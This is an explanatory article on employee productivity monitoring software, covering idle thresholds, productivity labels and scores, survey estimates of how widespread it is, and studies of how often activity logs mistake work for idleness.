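# Software that judges workers' productivity: errors, unfairness and the law when time is flagged as unproductive

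## What is productivity monitoring software, and how common is it?

Productivity monitoring software records signs of activity on the devices people work with, such as keystrokes, mouse movement, open programs and barcode scans, and uses them to judge which periods were spent working. Employers use it in offices, hospitals and warehouses, and for staff who work from home. A remote employee might print out a contract and read it for twenty minutes without touching her keyboard or mouse. The software's dashboard would then show her manager twenty idle minutes.

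The software correctly records that the keyboard was still for twenty minutes. The error is to infer from this that the person was not working. *Digital Surveillance* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit arm, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), draws on interviews with eleven organisations and a review of 122 studies. Four of the organisations said that productivity measures can miss part of a job. One researcher gave the examples of research, reading and helping others.

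### What the software counts

Productivity monitoring software collects activity data, such as records of keystrokes, clicks, mouse movement, open programs, websites, screenshots or scans. Active time is time in which the software recorded enough activity to count the worker as working. Idle time is time in which it recorded too little activity, or none, for longer than a set limit. This limit, called the idle threshold, varies between products and employers. Many products also give each program or website a productivity category (productive, neutral or unproductive), so a person can type all morning and still be rated poorly because the website they typed on is categorised as unproductive. A productivity score combines these measures into one number per worker. A flag marks a period or a worker as unproductive or suspicious.

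If the software flags the contract reader as unproductive, she is a false positive, because she was working. The twenty minutes are also called a false positive. A false negative is the opposite error, in which the software counts someone as working when they are not. For example, it records active time for a colleague who scrolls up and down a spreadsheet while chatting to a friend on the phone.

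Two concepts from measurement theory help distinguish the software's possible faults. Criterion validity is how closely a measure matches a trusted record of the same thing. If an observer sitting beside a group of clerks logs 400 minutes of work, and the software counts only 320 of them as active, it has missed a fifth of the work, which is a failure of criterion validity. Construct validity is whether a measure captures the quality it is named after, which here is productivity. Software might correctly record that two insurance clerks each worked for seven hours, when one settled thirty claims and the other settled twelve, four of which came back with mistakes. The employer couldn't tell from those times which clerk was more productive. Better sensors can raise criterion validity, but they do little for construct validity as long as what they sense is activity.

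Security monitoring often draws on the same logs as productivity monitoring, but security teams use them to check whether someone copied the customer list or opened an infected file, not whether someone took long breaks. Employers sometimes use one kind of tool for the other purpose. Trade association representatives told GAO that most surveillance tools were built for safety and security and could do a poor job of measuring productivity.

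An employer can count finished work, such as claims settled or parcels packed, without monitoring the time in between. In a warehouse, the scanner does both, because it counts parcels and records the time of each scan, which also gives the length of every gap between scans.

### Why employers buy it, and who sees the results

Employers mostly use this software for ordinary reasons. A law firm or design agency that bills by the hour has to show clients how the time was spent, and people are bad at remembering that days later. A manager whose team works from home can no longer see who has too much work and who has too little. Activity data, read carefully, might show that one clerk is still at the computer at nine every night and that the team needs another worker.

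Some people claim time they have not worked. CBS News describes a Canadian company that used monitoring software to prove that an accountant was doing personal tasks while she claimed to be working, and won an order that she repay some of her wages. Companies also often cite security as a reason for monitoring, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Workplace surveillance is becoming the new normal for U.S. workers* (2021). The trade outlet The Stack, summarising an earlier GAO report, adds efficiency, performance and safety.

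Managers who use such tools tend to like them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). "Algorithmic management" is its term for software that takes over some of a manager's tasks, from drawing up shifts to tracking work speed. In the survey, 60% of managers thought the software had improved their decisions, chiefly through more information and greater speed, though nobody checked whether it had. Among managers who use the tools, 28% said it was unclear who answers for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic.

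Managers are more likely than the general public to support productivity monitoring. In YouGov's *Workplace Monitoring* (2022), a poll of 1,000 American adults, 36% supported employers' tracking of active and idle time and 48% opposed it. Among people with at least one direct report, 55% supported it.

The reports usually go to line managers, and summaries go to personnel departments and senior management. Some employers show workers their own figures, or everybody's on a leaderboard. Researchers at Northeastern University found that monitoring platforms also exposed information about workers to outside companies, including providers of analytics, advertising and financial services, which may pass it on.

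### A short history

In the 1880s the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor began timing workers at a Philadelphia steel company with a stopwatch, splitting each job into small motions and setting a standard time for each. Those studies are a clear ancestor of today's software. *From Taylorism to Algorithmic Management*, a comparison of six industries in seven countries, treats them as one but stresses how much more data firms can now collect on each individual. Taylor's timekeeper also stood next to the worker and could see that a man who had stopped cutting metal was sharpening his tool, while software that reads activity data can detect only that the machine has stopped.

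Call centres made it possible to time workers without watching them, because the telephone system logs each call and therefore the gaps between calls. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workers' posts on Reddit, associates electronic monitoring since the 1990s with call centres and manufacturing. It describes how monitoring spread rapidly during the COVID-19 pandemic to better-paid creative and technical jobs, where it had been uncommon.

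The figures for that expansion come mostly from consultancies. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) collects several of them. Gartner found that the share of large firms using electronic monitoring had doubled since the start of the pandemic, to about 60%. In a 2022 PwC survey, 37% of human-resources leaders had already introduced electronic monitoring of remote workers' productivity, and another 35% were considering or planning it. Hertel-Fernandez fairly criticizes much of this private-sector research for not disclosing its methods. The increase is still believable, though the exact percentages deserve less trust.

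Vendors have been adding AI features since about 2023. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) describes AI-powered cameras that some workers must leave on at their computers so that the employer can track whether they stay focused on the documents they are supposed to read or edit. Such a camera might correctly record that the contract reader is working, or it might mark her down for looking away from the screen. Most of what this software does is much simpler, though. A timer and a threshold are enough to record twenty idle minutes, and the OECD points out that algorithmic management tools need not involve AI.

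### How many workers it covers

Published estimates of how common productivity monitoring software is range from about one in ten to nine in ten. The results of the better surveys conflict less than this range suggests, because the surveys measured different things.

The OECD survey of employers covered France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It listed fifteen uses of software, of which four were for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them. The list did not include idle time, and the closest items were work time, work speed and task completion.

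*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports on the largest survey of workers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre commissioned the telephone interviews with 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Employees answered ten questions about monitoring, including "Are your keystrokes, screen, or document usage monitored by your employer?"

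Two recent surveys asked workers in the United States about monitoring. One question in Hertel-Fernandez's online survey of 1,273 workers in July 2024 was how regularly their organisation would "track your productivity electronically, such as tracking how fast you work". *Most Americans Feel Good About Their Job Security but Not Their Pay* (Lin, Horowitz and Fry, 2024), from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, asked employees which of several things their employer monitors. The older YouGov poll included fewer than 500 people in work, but its wording comes closest to idle-time tracking. The table lists the questions roughly from broadest to narrowest.

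| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Managers, United States | Any of 15 tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers | 90% |
| OECD | Managers, four EU countries | Any of the same 15 tools | 79% |
| Hertel-Fernandez | Workers, United States | Any electronic monitoring, including cameras and location | 68.5% |
| OECD | Managers, four EU countries | Any of the seven monitoring tools | 67% |
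| Pew Research Center | Employees, United States | How quickly they complete tasks | 43% |
| Hertel-Fernandez | Workers, United States | Electronic tracking of productivity | 37% |
| Pew Research Center | Employees, United States | Use of the work computer, such as time in apps or websites visited | 35% |
| YouGov | Workers, United States | Active and idle time | 30% |
| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | Employees, EU | Automatic ranking against colleagues | 12% |
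| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | Employees, EU | Keystrokes, screen or document use | 11% |

Estimates vary partly because some come from managers describing their whole firm and others from workers describing their own jobs. If a company of 1,000 people tracks only 50 warehouse pickers, its manager will truthfully report tracking even though 950 of its workers would truthfully report none. Workers may also be unaware of software that runs silently. Only about half of the monitored employees in the EU survey had heard about the monitoring from their employer, and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues accept that their figures may be too low because some workers don't know they are monitored. Hertel-Fernandez adds that workers can also wrongly assume they are being tracked.

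The breadth of the question matters at least as much. The OECD's headline figure counts a firm as an adopter even if its software only draws up the shift rota, and the OECD attributes its high rates to this broad definition. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues object that such a definition lumps together companies that only log working hours and companies that combine intrusive surveillance with automated evaluation. Their data support the objection, since 37% of EU employees have their working hours tracked digitally, more than three times the share whose keystrokes, screens or documents are monitored.

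The breadth of the definition cannot fully explain the high figures for the United States, however. More than three-quarters of American managers told the OECD that their firms provide ten or more of the fifteen tools. Even for tools that evaluate workers, adoption there averages about 90%, compared with 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. American workers also report more computer monitoring than Europeans do, though the questions were not identical, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that legal restrictions could be limiting monitoring in countries such as Germany and Greece, which may explain part of the gap.

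None of these surveys measured how many people receive an individual productivity score built from activity data. The closest figure comes from the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a brief on the same European survey. It puts 9% of workers in a group subject to both digital activity monitoring and automated evaluation, such as rankings or reward points, and another 2% in a group subject to every type of monitoring and algorithmic management it distinguishes. The combined figure, roughly one worker in nine, is only an approximation because the survey didn't establish whether the evaluation used the activity data.

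Polls by companies with something to sell deserve much less weight. ExpressVPN published its *U.S. survey* of 1,500 employers and 1,500 employees alongside the claim that over 73% of companies use online monitoring tools, but it sells privacy software and benefits from alarm about surveillance. ADP Research's *People at Work 2025* (2025) has a far bigger sample of nearly 38,000 workers in 34 markets, almost a third of whom feel constantly watched. However, ADP sells payroll and personnel software, and workers may feel watched by a supervisor rather than by software.

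Some groups of workers are monitored more than others. Within the EU, the share of employees reporting that their employer monitors keystrokes, screens or documents ranges from 4% in Hungary to 20% in Malta and Luxembourg. It reaches 28% among bank tellers and 40% in gambling and betting, though each of these two figures is based on only about 130 people. Monitoring of digital activity is also slightly more common among people who work from home. In the American survey, 82% of Black workers and 73% of Hispanic workers reported some form of electronic monitoring, compared with 65% of white workers. Hertel-Fernandez attributes the difference to the occupations and industries they work in. The highest rates are among people who find their work through online platforms. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, a European survey published in early 2026, three-quarters of these workers reported constant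 time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens.

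## How does the software decide that time was unproductive?

Productivity monitoring software records keyboard and mouse input, compares each gap in that input with an idle threshold, and looks up the productivity category of the program or website on the screen. It combines the results into a score, which the employer can compare with a target or with other workers' scores. The employer chooses the settings or leaves them at the vendor's defaults, and changing a setting can change the score a lot even if the work stays the same.

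### Recording the input

A small program on the worker's computer, which vendors call an agent, records key presses, clicks, mouse movements and which window is active. Only the active window counts, according to Teramind's *Productivity Metrics FAQ*, a guide to one of the more elaborate monitoring products. If a worker watches a training video on one monitor while a chat window is active on the other, the software counts the time as use of the chat program.

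Products differ over what counts as input. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, labels every second active or inactive, and any mouse movement makes a second active. Its competitor Insightful counts only typing, clicks and scrolling, not mouse movement, according to Dakic's *What is Idle time*. Someone who moves the pointer along the lines of a document while reading is therefore active in Hubstaff and idle in Insightful. In both products, the label doesn't depend on what the person types. Hubstaff stores only whether each second contained some input, not which keys were pressed.

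Technical faults at this stage affect every later figure. Hubstaff lists stuck keys as one such fault, since they produce input when nobody is typing. Dakic warns that repeated brief disconnections, especially on a VPN over mobile data, can cause Insightful to log worked hours as idle.

### Turning gaps into idle time

Nobody types without a pause, so the software ignores gaps shorter than the idle threshold. Products treat longer gaps in different ways.

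When a gap in input exceeds the threshold, Insightful counts the whole gap as idle, back to the last input. In Dakic's example, an employee stops using the computer at 4:00 and starts again at 4:20. With the default threshold of two minutes, the software detects idle time at 4:02 but records it from 4:00, for a total of twenty minutes. Flowace follows the same rule, and so does KYP.ai, whose help page *How the passive time is being tracked?* gives a default threshold of three minutes.

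An excess-only rule counts only the part of a gap beyond the threshold as idle. CurrentWare's *How to track employee time away from the computer* describes this rule for the company's product BrowseReporter, with the example of someone who watches an hour-long webinar without touching the mouse. At the default threshold of twenty minutes, the report would show twenty active minutes and forty idle ones. On default settings, Insightful would record twenty idle minutes for the remote employee who read a printed contract for twenty minutes, and BrowseReporter would record none.

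Teramind's documentation gives two conflicting rules for counting idle time. Under the FAQ's rule, fifteen minutes without input count as five idle minutes if the threshold is ten minutes. Under the rule in Teramind's *Are there different ways to understand idle time among employees?*, the software also reclassifies the minutes before the threshold, which would make all fifteen idle. The FAQ is probably the better guide, because it is more detailed and covers changes from August 2026. An employer who plans to discipline workers over idle time should test the software rather than rely on either page.

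ActivTrak, another large monitoring product, has a state between active and idle called "passive" time, which is meant to cover reading, listening and watching. According to ActivTrak's *Active Time and Passive Time*, the first two minutes without input count as active and the next five as passive, after which the software stops tracking and treats the person as inactive. (ActivTrak's *Glossary* ends passive time earlier, five minutes after the last input.) Passive time takes the category of whatever the worker was doing just before. In one of ActivTrak's own examples, Jose leaves an Excel sheet open and takes an eight-minute break. With passive time set to start at three minutes and stop at ten, the software records the break as three minutes of productive active time and five of productive passive time.

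Time Doctor instead stops the clock when a worker has been inactive for too long. The default limit is fifteen minutes, according to Time Doctor's *How To Configure And Use Timeout After Settings*, and a sixty-second countdown appears first in the versions of the program that workers can see. Time Doctor's *For Managers and Administrators* explains that what happens next depends on whether the employer allows manual time. If so, the worker can confirm in a pop-up that she was working, and the software fills the gap with time labelled "Away from computer", which a manager can later reject. If not, she can only say that she is resuming work. Time Doctor says the limit directly affects payroll calculations, so these settings can affect her wages.

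Hubstaff also asks the worker whether to keep the idle time, discard it or assign it to another project. According to Hubstaff, the employer can instead set the software to always keep or never keep idle time, for everyone or for one person. The default threshold is twenty minutes in Hubstaff's general guide but five in its *Idle Time alert (inactivity warning)*.

| Product | Default threshold | Other settings | Treatment of a longer gap |
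|---|---|---|---|
| Insightful | 2 minutes | 30 seconds to 10 minutes | The whole gap is idle |
| ActivTrak | 2 minutes | Adjustable start and end of passive time | Passive at first, then inactive |
| Hubstaff | 5 or 20 minutes (pages conflict) | 5, 10 or 20 minutes, custom, or never | Worker keeps or discards it, unless the employer has fixed the answer |
| Teramind | 10 minutes | Adjustable for each monitoring profile | Excess only, or the whole gap (pages conflict) |
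| Time Doctor | 15 minutes | 3 minutes to 6 hours | Tracking stops |
| BrowseReporter | 20 minutes | Any number the employer enters | Only the excess is idle |

Administrators set the idle threshold in Insightful and ActivTrak. In Time Doctor, account owners and administrators can set a different one for each worker. Time Doctor recommends starting at fifteen to thirty minutes for office work that involves thinking and reading, with shorter limits for jobs that require constant input, such as data entry. Several products also let the employer exempt certain programs. Insightful has an "Always Active" setting for meeting software. Without it, a worker listening quietly on a video call starts to count as idle after two minutes. Intelogos uses a separate, longer threshold for communication tools.

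### What the threshold does to two hours of work

Suppose someone works for 120 minutes without a break. The time consists of 32 minutes of continuous input, twenty gaps of one minute, eight gaps of four minutes and three gaps of twelve minutes. She spends the gaps reading, thinking and talking to a colleague about the job, so a perfect measure would count all 120 minutes as work.

Under the whole-gap rule, a 30-second threshold makes every gap idle, so only the 32 minutes of input count as active. With a three-minute threshold, the one-minute gaps also count, which adds 20 minutes. With a five-minute threshold, the four-minute gaps count too, which adds another 32. The threshold has to be longer than twelve minutes for all of her time to count as active.

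| Idle threshold | Active time, whole-gap rule | Active time, excess-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 32 minutes (27%) | 47.5 minutes (40%) |
| 3 minutes | 52 minutes (43%) | 85 minutes (71%) |
| 5 minutes | 84 minutes (70%) | 99 minutes (83%) |
| 15 minutes | 120 minutes (100%) | 120 minutes (100%) |

Three and five minutes are neighbouring options on Insightful's menu, so an administrator could raise this worker from 43% to 70% by moving up one option. Even the longest option, ten minutes, would not take her to 100%, because three of her gaps last twelve minutes.

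The excess-only rule flags less time as unproductive because it doesn't count the part of a long gap that falls within the threshold. With a three-minute threshold, eleven of her gaps are too long, so the two columns differ by eleven times three minutes, or 33 minutes. Small differences in gap length also affect the result less under this rule. With a five-minute threshold, a gap of five minutes and one second counts as one second of unproductive time under the excess-only rule, but as five minutes and one second under the whole-gap rule.

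That leniency applies to real breaks as well. With a ten-minute threshold, a fifteen-minute coffee break counts as ten active minutes and five idle ones, and a nine-minute break leaves no idle time under either rule. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and the employer can't determine the best threshold from the activity data alone.

### Percentages of active seconds

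Many products also report an activity percentage that uses no idle threshold. Hubstaff divides the number of seconds with input by the 600 seconds in a ten-minute period. The worker above would score 27% whatever idle threshold her employer set, assuming that every second of her 32 minutes contained some input. In one of Hubstaff's examples, a person who types for thirty seconds and then watches a training video for nine and a half minutes scores 5%. Hubstaff says that people with scores of 75% and 25% can often both be working productively.

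These percentages depend heavily on the length of the time slice. Monitask's *How activity levels are calculated?* describes a similar percentage based on ten-second slices, so someone who presses one key every ten seconds would score 100% in Monitask and 10% in Hubstaff. Time Doctor reports both idle minutes and idle seconds, and its *How to Understand Idle Times in the Activity Summary Report* notes that a single key press makes a whole minute active. Someone who presses one key a minute would have no idle minutes but about 98% idle seconds. TMetric's *Measuring Activity Level and Online Time* describes a more generous measure, in which any slight mouse movement makes a full ten minutes count as "online". By that measure, the worker in the 120-minute example would be online for at least 90 minutes, because each of her twelve-minute gaps can contain at most one complete ten-minute slice.

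Some activity percentages measure the intensity of input rather than how often it occurs. Teramind scores keystrokes, clicks and mouse movement in each five-minute interval and uses the highest of the three scores. About 60 keystrokes a minute, 30 clicks a minute or continuous mouse movement gives a score of 100%. Teramind warns that reading, meetings and phone calls produce low scores even when the employee is busy, and advises against using the figure on its own.

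### Labelling programs and websites

Input data can indicate that someone was at the computer, but not whether the activity was part of the job. The software relies on productivity ratings to judge that. According to Time Doctor's *How to Adjust Productivity Ratings*, Facebook is rated unproductive by default, Microsoft Excel is rated productive, and many other programs are unrated. An employer can change a rating for the whole company, a group or one person, and the narrowest setting applies. Managers can't change ratings unless the company gives them permission.

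These exceptions matter because the same website can be work for one person and a distraction for another. A marketing team may need Facebook all day. If the employer labels Facebook productive only for the marketing group, a marketer in that group gets the right label. But if she also belongs to a second group, Time Doctor uses the company-wide label unless someone has set one for her personally. ActivTrak instead uses the label from whichever of her groups comes first on the list, according to its *Activity Classification*.

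Unlabelled programs cause a less visible problem. ActivTrak's glossary defines "Non-Business Time" as unproductive time plus unclassified time, so a morning that a designer spends learning a new tool can appear as time not spent working until an administrator labels the tool. Insightful can be set not to track certain programs, but Dakic notes that it then logs time in them as idle, however much the person types.

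Some changes to settings alter past reports. When an administrator changes a company-wide label in Time Doctor, old reports change too. Teramind applies a new label only to new activity unless the administrator chooses to update earlier records. In ActivTrak and BrowseReporter, changing the idle threshold doesn't affect old data. Anyone comparing two months of figures would need to know which settings changed in between.

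### From labels to a score and a target

The simplest score is a share of time. Time Doctor divides the time spent in productive programs by all the time it has tracked on the computer. Its *Understanding Productivity Calculation* gives the example of 24.04 productive hours out of 24.91, or 96.51%. Time in neutral or unrated programs counts toward the total but not toward the productive hours, so it lowers the percentage as much as time in unproductive programs does.

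Controlio's *Productivity Score* uses five levels with weights from 0 to 4:

Score = 25 × (d + 2n + 3p + 4vp) ÷ (vd + d + n + p + vp)

Here vp is time in programs labelled very productive, p productive, n neutral, d distracting and vd very distracting. An eight-hour day with two very productive hours, three productive, two neutral and one distracting has a weighted sum of 8 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 22 and a score of 25 × 22 ÷ 8, or about 69. If an administrator relabels the program behind the three productive hours as neutral, the score drops to 59. The same change would have a larger effect under Time Doctor's formula, lowering the result from 63% to 25% if both productive and very productive time counted as productive.

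Employers judge a worker's score by comparing it with a benchmark. Teramind's *Employee Idle Time Tracking Software* proposes that developers and call-centre agents should stay in an "optimal" range of 70–80% active. Time Doctor puts typical idle time at 30–60% for software developers, 40–70% for sales staff and 5–10% for data entry specialists. By those figures, a typical developer is active 40–70% of the time, which is mostly below Teramind's range.

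This conflict may come partly from differences in how time is counted, since a ten-minute threshold counts short pauses as active time and Time Doctor's minute-by-minute method doesn't. That is a good reason not to apply one product's target in another. In the 120-minute example, the worker is far below a 70% target with a three-minute threshold but meets it exactly with a five-minute threshold.

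Comparing workers with colleagues avoids some of this, provided they do similar work under identical settings. Time Doctor recommends comparing people in similar roles over time, but its own limit can distort the comparison. A worker whose tracking stops after three idle minutes may show substantially fewer idle minutes than one whose tracking runs on for thirty, because the software records less of each gap. *The Best Platforms to Provide Accurate Workforce Productivity Insights (2026)*, by Mukherjee, reports that Time Doctor can also compare a team with anonymised data from more than 260,000 employees. Mukherjee writes for Hubstaff, a competitor of Time Doctor, but reasonably argues against applying one benchmark to people in different roles. Hubstaff also discourages quotas based on activity rates.

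When a worker crosses a threshold, the software can respond without a manager's involvement. For example, an employer can set a rule in Teramind that shows a warning or locks the computer when someone has been idle too long.

### What AI adds

AI has changed labelling more widely than any other step. ActivTrak automatically classifies more than 90% of activity time, using anonymised data from other customers and information about common roles and industries. Insightful can now label new programs and websites in real time. Pavlovic's *Introducing Automatic Productivity Labeling* describes two modes, one that applies labels without the administrator's input and one that only recommends them.

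WebWork's *Automated Smart Classification for Apps and Websites* describes as AI a feature that simply gives an unlabelled program whatever label is most common across WebWork's other workspaces. This method will classify most programs correctly in most offices, but it will be wrong for a recruiter whose job is to search a social network that other employers consider a distraction.

Models that read the screen are a bigger departure, because they can take account of what a worker is doing inside a program. Citrix's *AI-powered insights for session recording* describes one such system. Citrix sells remote-desktop software, and employers can record workers' sessions as video. An administrator picks a recording and starts the analysis. The software samples frames from the video, counts a frame as changed if a set percentage of its pixels have changed, and sends frames in batches to a multimodal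 language model, which can interpret images as well as text. The employer supplies the model, for example through Microsoft's Azure service or from Google's Gemini series.

The model follows a written prompt describing what to look for. The administrator enters the worker's job and typical daily tasks, lists the programs that count as productive and the types of program that count as distractions, and can set the number of seconds used to detect inactivity. The report shows the proportion of time spent on productive activities, marks the main blocks of time with links to the recording, and divides the session into active work, idle time and distractions. Recordings shorter than fifteen minutes get only a basic summary.

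In principle, such a model could tell a video about tax rules from a football match on the same website, which a list of website names cannot do. But it still depends on the employer's description of the job, lists and inactivity setting. The screen is also its only evidence of what the worker is doing. Reading one page of a contract on screen for ten minutes changes almost no pixels, and reading it on paper leaves no trace on the screen. Citrix offers no warranty that the output is accurate or free of errors.

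TimeCamp's *AI Time Tracker* uses screenshots to suggest which project or task the time belongs to, and it learns from the worker's corrections. This helps with billing but doesn't by itself decide whether the time was productive.

Other features look for unusual patterns. Teramind's *Enterprise AI Productivity Monitoring Software* advertises machine learning that sets a baseline of behaviour and detects "performance drift" from it. Such a change may well deserve a manager's attention, but it could equally come from a new project or a week of training. Teramind states that human managers keep full control over evaluations and disciplinary decisions.

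According to a promotional article in AZ Big Media, WebWork released a feature in January 2026 that highlights workers without a manager having to ask. WebWork's *Smart Monitoring* lists five possible results for each worker: positive, neutral, attention needed, negative and irregular activity risk. Each result comes with a written explanation and a one-phrase summary. The summary saves the manager time, but she may read "attention needed" without seeing the threshold and labels that produced it.

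Software still uses fixed rules for some tasks where a learned model might seem the obvious choice. To limit the effect of devices that fake mouse movement, ActivTrak caps active time on a single activity, at sixty minutes by default, so more than eight hours of fake activity appear as one hour. Taken literally, this rule would also shorten the record of an analyst who spends two uninterrupted hours on a financial model in Excel, which ActivTrak's glossary gives as an example of focused work.

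### Scanners and webcams

In a warehouse, the software measures activity by barcode scans instead of key presses. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes how many Amazon warehouse employees are tracked continuously through handheld scanners, badge swipes and workstation software. Amazon calls otherwise unexplained gaps between scans "time off task". Website Planet describes this as a measure of how long and how often workers take breaks, though a gap between scans does not prove that anyone took a break. It adds that automatic alerts notify managers when productivity is low.

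A picker might scan one item at 10:02 and the next at 10:14 because a pallet was blocking the aisle. With a ten-minute threshold, a rule that counts the whole gap would record twelve idle minutes, while one that counts only the time over the threshold would record two. A typist can produce several inputs a second, but a picker has to walk, find the shelf and lift the item before scanning it, so even a perfect shift consists mostly of gaps. The threshold has to allow for the longest ordinary walk as well as for blocked aisles and missing stock. Amazon's French warehouses used scanner indicators that also inferred idleness from gaps between scans, and these led to a data-protection case.

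A webcam check can work the same way, looking for a face instead of a key press. The software would examine an image every so often and count the worker as absent after enough consecutive images without a face. A stricter version would also check where the eyes point, so the contract reader could pass the face check but fail the eye check. A colleague who paces the room during a client call would fail both, and someone who stares at the screen while planning a holiday would pass both.

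## How often does it mistake work for idleness?

Productivity monitoring software rarely mistakes work for idleness in some jobs, but does so for much of the day in others. A data entry clerk types almost constantly, so few of her pauses exceed the idle threshold. A doctor may spend most of a shift at the bedside, away from any keyboard. An error rate measured in one job, at one threshold, is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another. Hospitals are the best-studied case because researchers have checked clinicians' computer logs against screen recordings and observers' notes.

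### Where the errors come from

Much work happens away from the computer. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* notes that emergency doctors may treat acutely ill patients or carry out procedures without using the computerised record at the same time. Office workers also leave their computers, for example to attend a meeting or visit a building site. The software has no data on what workers do during that time, so better analysis of the same data can't show whether they were working.

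Other work happens at the screen but produces no input, such as reading, thinking or listening to a caller. Whether leaving it out is a mistake depends on what the figure is for. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* measured how fast clinicians write notes and stopped the clock at the last keystroke, so time a doctor spent talking to a patient or answering the telephone dropped out. This is sensible for measuring writing speed but would be wrong for measuring working time. *Quantifying the impacts of posture changes on office worker productivity* uses the number of keystrokes and clicks as a proxy for productivity. It leaves out scrolling and mouse movement because they are often passive, so it would record almost no productivity for a lawyer scrolling through a long judgment.

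Work on another device looks like absence. A sales representative who spends half an hour answering customers from her phone appears idle on her laptop. Logs can also miss work inside the program they cover. Emergency doctors use an electronic board to follow test results and pending work for several patients at once. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* notes that the activity log can't be used to estimate time on this board, although the board takes up the second-largest share of doctors' time in the electronic health record during a shift.

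Some errors affect even people who are typing steadily. The software can record their time as unproductive because a program is mislabelled, or as idle because of a technical fault, such as the lost connections that Insightful warns about.

The software makes the opposite error when it counts personal computer use, such as booking a holiday, as work. In a daily total, these false negatives can cancel out false positives. If the software misses forty minutes of reading for work and counts forty minutes of online shopping as work, the total is correct even though eighty minutes are misclassified.

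### What the vendors of health records have shown

Hospitals and clinics keep their patients' files in programs called electronic health records. In the United States, certified systems must keep an audit log of who viewed, edited or printed any part of a file. Vendors and researchers use these logs to estimate how long clinicians spend in the record. Much of this research is about workload and burnout rather than catching idlers, but researchers still have to interpret gaps in activity, as an office manager does. Three minutes without a logged action could mean that a doctor was reading a note or that she had walked away.

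The two largest vendors treat gaps in activity differently. Epic's measure stops counting after five seconds without mouse movement, keystrokes or clicks, according to *National trends in oncology specialists’ EHR inbox work, 2019-2022*. Cerner's counts time as active if logged actions are less than 45 seconds apart. It also counts as active any minute with more than 15 keystrokes, three mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement.

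Suppose a doctor opens a laboratory report, reads it for forty seconds without touching the mouse and then opens the next one. Epic's measure would count at most five of those seconds. Cerner's would count all forty, because the two actions are less than 45 seconds apart. If she took fifty seconds, the gap would exceed Cerner's limit.

Few researchers have checked how accurate such measures are. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies published between July 2019 and December 2021, and only eight of them reported any validation. Three compared trainee doctors' working hours with self-reports or GPS tracking, two checked which clinicians had dealt with which patients, and two compared time in the record with the clinicians' own estimates. One compared the logs with screen recordings.

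Self-reports are a poor standard for this purpose, so when a log differs from a doctor's memory, the log may well be right. *Validated assessment tools for screen media use*, a systematic review, describes one study in which people's reports of their computer use had a correlation of 0.50 with direct observation. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.) In two other studies, the correlation between self-reports and tracking software was 0.51 and 0.29.

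Of the 58 studies that measured active use of the record, 24 didn't explain how they defined it or point to an explanation elsewhere. Seventeen articles warned that current measures may undercount use of the record, for example when a clinician reads without clicking, and six warned of overcounting. These are counts of warnings rather than measured error rates, so they don't establish that undercounting is three times as common.

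One article in the review describes a comparison of Cerner's log-based measures with direct observation of 337 clinicians in five health systems, but nobody had published the results as of 2022. Arndt, Micek and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Refining Vendor-Defined Measures to Accurately Quantify EHR Workload* that neither Epic's nor Cerner's method had been publicly validated and that both probably undercount activities such as reading notes.

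*Accuracy of Physician Electronic Health Record Usage Analytics using Clinical Test Cases* describes a small test that a mental health hospital in Toronto ran on Cerner's figures. Over three days, a research assistant worked through ten scripted runs with invented patients, pausing now and then as a real doctor would. She timed each task and recorded the screen. Her measurements differed from Cerner's by 9% to 60%, depending on the measure. Total time in the record and time spent on orders were off by less than 20%. But on one of the three days, the figures for writing documentation and reviewing charts were off by 57% to 60%. One reason for such differences was that the software could count time spent on documentation as time in another part of the chart.

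A three-day test by one person can't establish a general error rate. The hospital's team took the results as support for using the data, but advised looking at percentage changes instead of absolute times where the two diverge widely. That is reasonable for judging whether a training course saved a department time, but it doesn't help a doctor whose manager is looking at her figures for a single day.

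Researchers can test desktop monitoring software in the same way. *Examining workweek variations in computer usage patterns* used an ergonomic program, RSIGuard, on the computers of 789 people and cites earlier studies that it says validated the program for measuring computer usage and productivity. RSIGuard records data such as hours of keyboard and mouse use, words typed and typing errors. Accurate figures for these would be good evidence of how people used their computers, but not of whether they were working when they weren't using them. An employer choosing productivity monitoring software could reasonably ask the vendor for error rates based on direct observation of people in similar jobs, at the threshold the employer plans to use.

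### Why an idle threshold can't be read on its own

Magon, Helkey and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Conversion Factors from EHR Event Log Data*, tried to convert between the vendor's measure and those that researchers build from raw logs. Their six months of data on 242 primary care physicians at a Californian medical centre and its affiliates included 53.7 million logged events and 6,850 figures from Signal, Epic's reporting tool. For each of five measures of time, they looked for the inactivity threshold that made the raw log agree best with Epic's figure.

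The best threshold was 90 seconds for time in Visit Navigator, a part of the record, and 360 seconds for "pajama time", time spent in the record outside normal working hours. Both are far longer than the five seconds in Epic's own rule.

This is probably because the two systems record different things. Epic's measure responds to keystrokes, clicks and mouse movement, while an audit log records actions such as opening a note. A doctor who types steadily for four minutes may never pause for five seconds, yet the log may show nothing between her opening the note and signing it. A five-second threshold on keystrokes can therefore be more lenient than a two-minute threshold on logged actions. Comparing thresholds between office products requires the same caution, because they also differ in what they count as input.

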